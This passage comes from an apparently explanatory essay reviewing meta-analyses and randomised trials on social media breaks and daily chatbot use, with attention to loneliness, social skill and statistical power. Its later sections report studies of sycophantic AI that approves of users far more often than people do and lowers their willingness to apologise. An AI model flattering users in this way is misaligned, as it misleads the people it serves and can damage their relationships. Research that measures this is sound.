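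Withdrawal is a reasonable guess, but people might also dislike a day without Instagram because it is dull or inconvenient. Short experiments also can't test the theory, because if people feel better without social media, that supports it, and if they feel worse, that can be explained as withdrawal. Only the longer experiments could count against it, so the conclusion depends heavily on how researchers average their results.

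### Why a simple average can mislead

Haidt and Rausch at first took a simple average of the studies' effects. Matthew Jané, a graduate student who specialises in meta-analysis, criticised this in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024). A simple average gives a tiny study as much influence as a huge one, although the tiny study's result is much more likely to be a fluke.

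Three hypothetical experiments show how much this can matter. In each, half the people give up social media. The sampling variance, which measures how far chance could push a result from the truth, is roughly 4 divided by the total number of people in the experiment.

| Experiment | People | Benefit (SD) | Sampling variance | Share of simple average | Share if the true effect is the same everywhere | Share if true effects vary |
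|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.60 | 0.100 | 33% | 2% | 16% |
| B | 100 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 33% | 5% | 29% |
| C | 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 33% | 93% | 55% |
| Average benefit | | | | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The simple average of the three experiments is 0.31 SD, even though Experiment C, by far the largest, found almost no effect. If all three measured the same true effect, the right weight for each would be 1 divided by its sampling variance. Experiment C would then get most of the weight, and the average would fall to 0.05 SD.

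But the true effect may differ between experiments, because one studied lonely students and another studied retired people. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this by adding the variance of the true effects, τ², to each study's sampling variance:

weight = 1 / (sampling variance + τ²)

For these three results, a standard formula gives a τ² of about 0.04. This makes the weights more equal, because even a perfectly measured effect in one group may differ from the effect in others. The average is now 0.20, with a confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.50. The average effect could therefore be zero, which reporting 0.31 alone would have hidden.

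With the real data, weighting changed the average much less than in this example. Jané put the benefit in the ten longer experiments at 0.18 SD instead of 0.20. The main change was the interval, which ran from just below zero to 0.36. Haidt and Rausch later added their own weighted average, 0.16, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.26. Jané's interval is probably wider because the model estimated one τ² for all 27 studies, and results varied a good deal across the shorter experiments.

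Neither interval supports a confident claim of no effect. Ferguson had decided in advance that an average effect below 0.21 SD would be too small to matter, and both intervals extend above that. Jané also calculated that the true effect in another multi-week experiment might lie between −0.30 and 0.65, so some groups might benefit a lot from quitting while others get worse.

### Does a longer break help more?

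Jané also objected to the two-week cut-off, which Haidt and Rausch chose after Ferguson had published the data. Jané instead treated length as a number of weeks and found almost no relationship between the length of a break and its benefit. One ten-week experiment, in which people who cut back did slightly worse, strongly influenced this result. Haidt and Rausch thought this experiment should not count because its participants had replaced social media with messaging and increased their total screen time.

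In *A Response to Jonathan Haidt's Response* (2024), Jané accepted that the first model had been too simple and tried a curved one. Benefits seemed to rise with the length of the break and then slowly fall, whether or not the ten-week experiment was included, but the estimates were too uncertain to conclude much. Changing the cut-off was more informative. If withdrawal can last two weeks, it is just as logical to count only breaks longer than two weeks, and doing so reduced the average benefit to 0.10 SD.

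Jané's analysis has a flaw too. Its code lists two experiments, Hunt 2018 and Hunt 2021, as one week long but also puts them in the multi-week group. Both found above-average benefits, so the mistake probably makes longer breaks look less helpful than they were.

The two sides disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Jané thinks social media probably harms mental health on average, and objected to a note on Haidt's tweet that cited the first critique as proof of no effect. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this* (2024), Jané also came to agree that Ferguson had miscalculated some effects and averaged outcomes that did not belong together. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* and found benefits from breaks of a week or more. Jané objected that they had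 chosen another cut-off and kept the faulty numbers. Jané then started a new meta-analysis, *The Effect of Social Media Reduction on Depression and Anxiety*, but took the first results down over concerns about data quality.

Haidt and Rausch correctly objected that Ferguson's average combined different kinds of studies, but they overstated the effect that remained after separating them, as Jané argued. Ferguson's 27 studies are too few and too varied to show how long a break has to be to have an effect.

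### Newer meta-analyses

Four later meta-analyses used new literature searches. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, covered both cutting down and quitting. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covered only quitting, and PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* summarises its results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (2025) was limited to depression. The largest is *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint from June 2026.

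| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Benefit of stopping or cutting down | Did longer breaks help more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 articles, 5,544 people | 0.17 SD on well-being | Not consistently |
| *The effects of social media abstinence* | Breaks of one day to about four weeks | Nothing significant on good feelings, bad feelings or life satisfaction | No |
| *Reducing Social Media Use* | 10 trials, 1,491 people | Fewer symptoms of depression | Not covered here |
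| *Effect of Social Media Constraints* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | 0.22 SD on depression, 0.19 on anxiety, 0.36 on well-being | Yes, for depression |

Most of the evidence now suggests that stopping social media use has a small short-term benefit. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that studies reporting no improvement do show less depression when depression is separated from other outcomes. That may explain some of the disagreement, but Burnell and colleagues found almost the same benefit for positive feelings as for negative ones.

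The averages may also be too high. Neither Burnell and colleagues nor the 2026 preprint can have included the 2020 election experiment, because 31,282 people completed it, more than the total in either analysis. That experiment found benefits of only 0.04 to 0.06 SD. If small experiments are more likely to be published when they find a benefit, a meta-analysis of them will exaggerate the benefit. However, the comparison group in the election experiment also took a week off, which might have reduced the difference.

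### Participants know that they have stopped

Participants in these experiments know whether they have given up social media, so researchers can't use a dummy treatment as they would in a drug trial. Participants who have read that phones make people miserable may feel better because they expect to, or may report what they think the researchers want to hear.

The election experiment partly dealt with this by asking everyone to deactivate, so both groups knew they were in a study of quitting. But one group knew it had quit for much longer. That group also stood to earn $125 more, which might have improved some people's mood. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that such effects are limited, but say they cannot rule them out.

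Hopeful expectations cannot explain all the results, because they should have made people feel better after a day without social media, and in the shortest experiments people felt worse. ScienceBlog describes a 2026 review of 40 randomised experiments in which average effects were close to zero even though participants expected a detox to help. If expectations inflated those results, the real benefit would be even smaller.

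Participants' expectations are less of a problem for measuring social skill than for measuring mood, provided that researchers test the skill. Someone who expects a month without ChatGPT to make them more perceptive may well rate their own empathy higher, but is unlikely to recognise many more facial expressions, except perhaps by trying harder. Ratings of filmed disagreements are also fairly safe from bias if the coders do not know what each participant gave up, but a partner who rates the participant usually will know.

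### A few weeks off cannot undo years

Deactivation experiments measure how much people improve when they stop using a platform, which can be very different from how much it harmed them. Someone who slept badly because of late-night scrolling may recover within days, but a girl who drifted away from her friends at thirteen will not get them back in five weeks.

Haidt and Rausch can fairly reply that a benefit from stopping is still evidence of harm, because it suggests that social media was making people feel worse at the time. But if people feel no better after a month off, the result doesn't show whether the harm was permanent, slow to heal or absent.

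This limit is much more serious for skills than for mood, because mood can change in an afternoon while learning to settle a quarrel takes years. Suppose that heavy chatbot use slows a child's social development by 0.1 SD a year, and that stopping restores the normal pace but doesn't reverse the delay. After five weeks, the children who stopped would be ahead of those who continued by only about 0.01 SD. Researchers would need more than 300,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 9,000 people for an effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the Facebook effect on mood.

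A short break could still help distinguish an unused skill from a lost one, since only the unused skill should return within weeks. Trials that assign people to talk to chatbots don't depend on recovery, but they also have to last long enough for a skill to decline.

The 40 experiments also included no children under 16, according to ScienceBlog. Children that age have the most social development still to come.

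### Quitting alone and quitting together

Haidt thinks social media harms whole cohorts of young people, not just individuals, because it changes what their friends do. When everyone in a class spends the evening on Instagram, a girl who deletes the app has nobody to meet. In a later part of the After Babel series, Haidt and Rausch predict that quitting will help more when a group does it together.

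Suppose a girl's own heavy use lowers her well-being by 0.05 SD, and heavy use by all her friends lowers it by another 0.20 SD because they no longer go out. An experiment that pays only her to stop will show a benefit of 0.05 SD, or no benefit if missing the group chat lowers her well-being by the same amount. But getting the whole group to stop would raise her well-being by 0.25 SD.

The example shows that small effects in individual experiments are compatible with large effects on a group, but it gives no reason to believe that the group effect exists. Friends' use could also be harmless, or even helpful if they arrange their meetings online. An individual experiment that finds little effect doesn't support Haidt's view. His prediction needs a separate test. Researchers could randomly assign whole schools or groups of friends to stop using social media, or study staggered launches and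 bans, which can change use for many people at once.

The argument is weaker for chatbots in one respect. People stay on Instagram partly because their friends are there, but someone who deletes Replika loses no human contact. An experiment in which individuals give up a chatbot should therefore miss less of the effect on mood than an Instagram experiment does.

Experiments in which people give up chatbots alone may miss effects on social skill, because practice usually takes two people. A teenager who gives up ChatGPT may want to talk through a quarrel with a friend who has already discussed it with a chatbot and considers it settled. Neither of them then gets the practice, even if researchers pay one of them to stop using chatbots. To find out whether giving up chatbots restores social skill, researchers should randomise whole friendship groups or school classes and compare the results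 with those from experiments in which people quit alone.

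## Randomised trials of daily AI conversation

Researchers can also randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot every day and others to do something else, rather than taking a technology away from people who already use it. The trials described here lasted only two to five weeks, and nearly all measured loneliness or related feelings, not social skill.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

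In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University recruited 183 adults with an average age of 34. They randomly assigned some to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and the others to play word games such as Wordle and Connections for the same amount of time. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots to prove they had done it. Both groups completed their task on about 6.6 days a week, and 155 people finished the trial.

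Word games are a sensible comparison because they also involve sitting alone and typing words into a screen. If the Replika group had become lonelier than the word-game group, the conversation itself would have been the likely cause. But because both tasks take the same amount of time, the trial could barely detect any effect of displacement, where time spent with the AI replaces time spent with people.

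The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, as measured by an 18-item questionnaire on topics such as belonging, friendships and relationships with relatives. They also gave similar answers when asked whether their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

The groups did differ on one measure, the desire for company. After a week, the Replika group scored 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group 1.46. The gap was about the same after two weeks but no longer significant by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe the difference as a greater desire to connect with other people. But the questions were only about whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so someone who wanted to talk to Replika could also score high. It's also unclear whether wanting more company is a good sign, since it might lead people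 to see their friends or might mean that the chatbot had left them unsatisfied.

The trial gives little support to the idea that AI companions are unusually habit-forming. Four weeks after it ended, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had kept playing. But researchers had told these participants to use Replika, and people who seek it out may well find it harder to stop.

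The trial's most interesting measure of social skill is participants' ratings of their own social competence, taken on the first and last days. The main text uses the first-day ratings to help predict who would see the chatbot as humanlike, but it does not report whether the two groups differed at the end. Guingrich and Graziano have posted their data publicly, so this comparison would be quick to make. It would be worth doing, although self-ratings are a poor guide to skill and the trial was too small to detect any but fairly large changes.

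### What a null result excludes

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that there is no effect, or that the trial had too few people to find it. A simple formula helps to tell these apart. If n people finish in each of two groups, the smallest effect that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The √(2/n) part is the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the difference between the two averages. By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the result would miss significance half the time by chance. For the result to be significant 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

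For the Replika trial, with about 78 people in each group, this gives

2.8 × √(2/78) ≈ 0.45 SD

That is a large effect for this field. The benefit of leaving Facebook for five extra weeks, for example, was about 0.06 SD. If three weeks of Replika had made people lonelier by 0.2 SD, this trial would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting it. Even if the two groups had ended with the same average, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from about −0.31 to 0.31 SD. The trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect on loneliness, but it provides very little evidence about a modest one.

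Researchers can detect smaller effects than the formula gives by adjusting for each person's starting score. Loneliness is fairly stable, so much of the spread in final scores comes from differences that existed at the start. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, this adjustment cuts the smallest detectable effect by 40%, from 0.45 to 0.27 SD.

The dose was also low. Ten minutes a day for 21 days adds up to three and a half hours of conversation, which a teenager who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day reaches within four days. A much larger trial could rule out smaller effects of this dose, but it would still provide little evidence about heavy use.

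### People who saw the chatbot as humanlike

Guingrich and Graziano suspected that the average hid a difference between people who treated Replika as a gadget and people who saw it as something like a person. To measure this second view, which psychologists call anthropomorphism, they asked participants how far they agreed that the chatbot was conscious, for example, or could feel pain or love.

In the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their social life and relationships more (a correlation of 0.52). They mostly thought the effect was good. People who had wanted company most on the first day were also more likely to see Replika as humanlike (0.40). Guingrich and Graziano interpret these findings as a causal chain, in which wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn makes it affect their human relationships.

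The trial randomised who got Replika, but not who saw it as a person, so its evidence for this chain is effectively a survey of 78 Replika users. Participants who enjoyed the app may have rated everything about it generously, including its mind and its influence on their friendships.

Two other results in the paper make me-too ratings of this kind a serious possibility. People in the word-game group who attributed more of a mind to their games also reported larger social effects from them (0.33), although seeing a mind in a game like Wordle is unlikely to change anyone's relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said that it had improved their relationships, but on the social health questionnaire they did not rate those relationships detectably better than other participants did.

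A proper test would randomise how humanlike the chatbot seems. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did almost exactly this with 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that joked, talked about its feelings and claimed to have had experiences to one that was cold and formal. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

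The manipulation clearly changed how people saw the AI. Compared with people who got the colder versions, those who got the warmer versions rated their AI about 14 points closer to a friend than a tool and about 11 points more conscious, both on 100-point scales. But their social health, a measure combining loneliness and social connection, was only 0.04 SD better, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This null result is far more informative than the Replika trial's because it is compatible with only very small average effects. If seeing a chatbot as humanlike strongly changed people's social lives within a month, this trial should have detected it.

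Kirk and colleagues also found that people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Effects measured after one conversation may therefore not last a month. Meanwhile, people with a warmer AI were sadder about saying goodbye and became more inclined to seek AI company in future. If they go on to get more of it, a longer trial could find effects that four weeks are too short to reveal.

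### Holding daily use constant

MIT and OpenAI ran the best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for 28 days in one of nine versions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of topic. Some people could discuss anything they liked. Others got a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

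Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare kinds of chatbot use but can't measure the effect of using a chatbot at all. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, and that people assigned personal topics were lonelier than people who could choose their topics. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any assigned condition and instead emphasises that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

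A likely source of trouble in the first version is that it held daily use constant, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time. The assignment itself affected how long people talked, with an average of 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Matching people on something the treatment had changed meant that the groups being compared were no longer random.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that voice has no effect on loneliness. Half of the people in each group happen to have a bad month and end it with a loneliness score of 3. The others have a good month and score 2. Everyone having a bad month talks to the chatbot for a long time, whichever version they have. Among people having a good month, those who have to type keep their conversations short, but half of those with voice talk for a long time because it is pleasant.

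| | Text group | Voice group |
|---|---|---|
| Bad month, long conversations | 100 people, score 3 | 100 people, score 3 |
| Good month, long conversations | Nobody | 50 people, score 2 |
| Good month, short conversations | 100 people, score 2 | 50 people, score 2 |
| Average among people with long conversations | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Average among people with short conversations | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average for the whole group | 2.50 | 2.50 |

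Overall, the groups are equally lonely, as they should be. But among people with long conversations, the voice users look less lonely because they include more cheerful people. An analysis that holds conversation time constant would therefore wrongly suggest that voice reduces loneliness. Adjusting for initial loneliness, as Fang and colleagues did, would not correct this, because the bad month began after that measurement.

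The first version's voice result has the same pattern as the example. The voice groups used the AI for longer, and they were less lonely once the analysis held time constant. This does not prove the result was an artefact. The same adjustment could also hide real harm, if voice made people lonelier by keeping them talking for longer. The simplest remedy is to compare the groups as randomly assigned, without adjusting for time. The first version's time-adjusted differences should therefore count for little beside the revised finding of no significant effect.

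The link with heavier use survived the revision, and many people quote it as evidence of harm. In the first version, people who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of others and were more dependent on the chatbot. But they chose to talk for longer. People who talk more because they are having a bad month, as in the example, would produce this result even if the chatbot were harmless. On this question, the trial's evidence is no better than a panel study's. Very few participants were also heavy users in the ordinary sense. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged 28. To learn what long conversations do, researchers would have to randomise the time itself, for example by paying some people to talk for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

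Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report another outcome from a 28-day study with OpenAI, presumably the same trial because it had the same number of participants and the same three kinds of topic. Daily personal conversations with AI, but not conversations on other topics, made people more inclined to take personal matters to AI and less inclined to take them to other people. If people acted on that preference for years, they would get less practice at confiding in each other. But this result is only a stated preference after a month, and the study had no group without AI to show how much preferences would have changed anyway.

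### A chatbot, a classmate or a journal

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues. They assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a first-year student they did not know, texting "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or writing a one-sentence journal entry.

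Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports reductions of about 9% with a peer, 2% with Sam and 2% with the journal. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting Sam or a peer, so the difference wasn't due to students ignoring the chatbot.

The chatbot, Sam, looks worse than a classmate but no worse than a journal, and students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing. Which comparison matters depends on what the student would otherwise be doing. The trial can't show whether Sam was better than nothing, because every group had something to do. The 2% fall could be a small benefit that chatbots and journals share, or it could be what happens to students as they settle in.

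The peer group also got more than text messages from a person. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the pairs met briefly in person before they started, and that a third of the participants with a human partner exchanged contact details at the end. A classmate can suggest a coffee or know about a party, which Sam could not do. So the trial compares a chatbot with the beginning of a possible friendship, which is arguably the right comparison for a new student but not for a housebound widower. The students were also not especially lonely at the start, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, told UBC that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people.

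The message logs are more relevant to social skill than the loneliness scores are. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less empathy to Sam than other students did to their peers. People who worry about lost practice would predict this. The trial didn't test whether two weeks of this made anyone worse at expressing empathy. To find out, the researchers could have paired every student with a new stranger at the end and compared how the students responded to the strangers' troubles.

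Besides varying the chatbot's warmth, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional subjects or UK policy. After a month, those who discussed emotions had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD. Compared with a separate set of participants who talked to the AI only once, the people who discussed emotions were no worse off, and the people who discussed policy were a little better off. This suggests that the difference reflects a benefit from discussing policy more than harm from discussing emotions. However, this comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the one-off and month-long studies.

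One small trial compared regular chatbot conversation with people's ordinary habits, which is closer to what most people want to know. As Guingrich and Graziano summarise it, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with chatbots for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them. They also came to like spending time with other people more.

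### A chatbot that agrees with its user

A chatbot's design could matter more than whether people use one at all. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 US adults in four groups. Participants in three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. The fourth group had no conversations. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be in the wrong, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, so that agreement could cause harm.

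People with the agreeable AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent just as much time with others and felt no less understood by them. This pattern is the early sign one would expect if chatbots raise people's expectations of each other, and it is some of the best evidence for any of the proposed mechanisms.

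The main weakness is again the comparison. The paper's main text compares satisfaction only between the agreeable and neutral AI groups, because satisfaction was measured weekly and the group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys. Flattery may have made people less satisfied with their friends, or talking through a problem with a neutral AI may have made people appreciate their friends more. Either way, the result suggests that less flattering chatbots are better for their users, which matters to companies. But only the first explanation would mean that people would have been better off without AI.

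Ibrahim and colleagues explain the lower satisfaction by saying that people with the agreeable AI felt almost as well understood by it as by other people. That may be right, but it relies on the same kind of reasoning as the anthropomorphism finding, because the researchers randomised how agreeable the AI was, not how well understood each person felt. They also suggest that agreeable AI could affect perspective-taking and other social skills if it leads people to have fewer or shallower conversations. Participants did not spend less time with other people, and the three-week trial did not test those skills.

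### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In the newest trial, Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers also checked whether people sent messages to ChatGPT from another device. Over 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

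The people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the others. They also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). They spent no more or less time working, and their mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness remained among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

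This support for displacement is unexpected because these participants mostly used AI as a tool, while the usual worry is about people who treat it as a friend. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. If people often start conversations by asking for help, an assistant could reduce social contact even for people who don't use it for company. But only about 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help or interaction that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% described little or no change in their social life.

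These results call for caution, partly because participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. The two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6, which may be why 86% of the two-week group finished and only 74% of the one-day group did. If contented people were more likely to drop out of the one-day group, its measured loneliness would be too high. Zhao and colleagues checked this by giving more weight to people who resembled the dropouts, and got similar results. The effect on loneliness was also close to the limit of what the trial could detect. Its p-value of 0.028 suggests that a true effect of exactly 0.10 SD would have reached significance only about 60% of the time. Significant estimates from such trials tend to be somewhat too large because smaller estimates do not reach significance.

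People who spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did. This fits poorly with the correlation between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial. If long conversations made people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

One trial found no effect of Replika, and another found less loneliness after two weeks without ChatGPT. These results do not contradict each other, because the Replika trial could have missed a small effect. An effect of 0.10 SD, for example, is less than a quarter of the smallest it could reliably detect. The table shows the formula's result for each trial, assuming equal groups where the sources do not give their sizes and without adjusting for starting scores.

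| Trial | Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Social chatbot use or usual habits | 89 and 60 | 0.47 SD |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 78 and 77 | 0.45 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot, peer or journal | About 99 | 0.40 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 263 and 237 | 0.25 SD |
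| Fang and colleagues | Text or one of two voices | About 327 | 0.22 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable or neutral AI | About 341 | 0.21 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder AI | About 720 | 0.15 SD |

Most of the larger trials did better than this because they adjusted for starting scores or surveyed people several times. Kirk and colleagues' interval for social health implies that they could have detected an effect of about 0.09 SD. Without either method, a trial would need nearly 1,600 people per group to detect 0.10 SD.

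The comparisons in the biggest trials are the least useful for deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, because Kirk, Fang and Ibrahim mainly compared one kind of AI conversation with another. If every kind did the same harm, those comparisons would not show it. The trials that compared AI with something else were mostly small.

### Few tests of skill

Some trials of AI meant to teach a skill do measure performance. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) concerns SOPHIE, a system for practising conversations about serious illness. The same team had found in an earlier randomised trial that practice with SOPHIE could improve this kind of communication. In the newer study, an automated assessor scored people's conversations. Scores for empathising and for empowering the patient rose from the first practice conversation to the second, but scores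 for being explicit did not change significantly.

The newer study had no group that went without practice or feedback, so people may have scored higher the second time simply because they knew what to expect. It also did not test whether they kept the skill or used it with real patients. The earlier trial does support the argument that rehearsal with AI can help, but it is not evidence about everyday chatbot use, where people rarely try to practise anything and the chatbot seldom tells them they handled a conversation badly.

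## Single-session experiments on apology and empathic response

Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured something closer to social behaviour than the longer trials did, although each experiment lasted only about 20 minutes. Both found sizeable effects. In one set, a chatbot that took people's side made them less willing to apologise, while in the other, a chatbot that criticised people's attempts to comfort someone made them better at it.

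### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approve of what users do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts (such as forging a former supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

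That figure seems to be a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, people approved in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models approved in 51% of cases and people in none, so a ratio would be undefined.

The human rate on Reddit was zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the forum had blamed. A model that answered at random would have sided with these writers half the time, so 51% could reflect poor judgment as well as flattery. To tell the two apart, the researchers would also need posts where the forum sided with the writer. The advice requests don't have this problem, but the rate there excludes replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies counted. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the 49% may not apply to current chatbots.

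Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (July 2026). Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, where people also flatter each other (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic and discourage people from using it.

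In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had used strangers with no stake in the dispute because many users see AI as a neutral outsider, and paid online workers gave similar results. They said it is an open question whether friends would side with the advice-seeker as often as AI does. The answer matters to somebody choosing between ChatGPT and a friend, but it doesn't affect the experiments that followed, which randomly assigned who received an agreeable reply.

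### Surer of being right, less willing to apologise

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes posted on Reddit. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either supported them or matched the Reddit users' verdict. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

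In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Some got a chatbot that approved of what they had done, and the others got one that disapproved. The table shows how the approval group differed from the disapproval group, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | 95% interval for repair |
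|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 (62% higher) | −1.34 (28% lower) | −1.65 to −1.03 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 (43% higher) | −1.04 (21% lower) | −1.36 to −0.71 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) | −0.75 to −0.22 |

The live chat is much closer to what people do at home, so the 10% figure deserves more weight than the 28%. Judging by its interval, the 10% corresponds to about a quarter of an SD. Participants in an imagined dispute know little beyond a short description and the reply they have just read, whereas people in a real quarrel know the other person and have usually decided who was at fault. Some will have apologised long ago, which leaves the chatbot little to change.

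Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed the effect on repair. Participants trusted replies less when they were labelled as AI, but were just as open to their influence. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective, although the researchers did not randomise that belief.

The best evidence about what people would do comes from the messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who got the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the approving one. Writing an apology is more demanding than ticking a box that says one is due. But the paper describes this task for the imagined disputes, where no real person would read the message, so participants risked nothing by apologising.

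### What the agreeable AI was compared with

These experiments had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot or to no chatbot at all. In the live chat, willingness to repair averaged roughly 4.4 with the approving AI and 4.9 with the disapproving one. Without a baseline, it is unclear whether the approving AI lowered willingness, the disapproving AI raised it, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

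Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral AI in a one-session study of 1,099 people, run alongside their three-week trial. The agreeable AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral AI did. Much of the effect in the live chat may therefore have come from the disapproving AI. Participants may also have taken the neutral AI's replies as approval, which would hide a real effect. The two studies don't contradict each other, because blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise to them.

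Another of their one-session studies is more relevant to lost practice. They asked 592 people to discuss a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral AI, and then to imagine raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Compared with the neutral group, people who had talked to the agreeable AI expected that it would take more effort to make this person understand (0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). The researchers didn't follow up to see whether participants skipped the real conversation, but those who did would lose practice at explaining themselves to somebody who might disagree.

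A fall in willingness to apologise isn't always bad, either. In the imagined disputes, Reddit readers had agreed that the writer was at fault, so an apology was presumably due. In the live chat, nobody had judged the conflicts, and the researchers had set up the second chatbot to disapprove. A woman who stopped lending money to a brother who never repaid her may well be right not to apologise, but that chatbot would have criticised her.

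Cheng told Stanford (2026) that people might lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. The experiments are a reason to take that worry seriously, but they measured a judgment about one conflict, and someone who decides they have nothing to apologise for may still know how to apologise.

### Comforting an AI, with and without a coach

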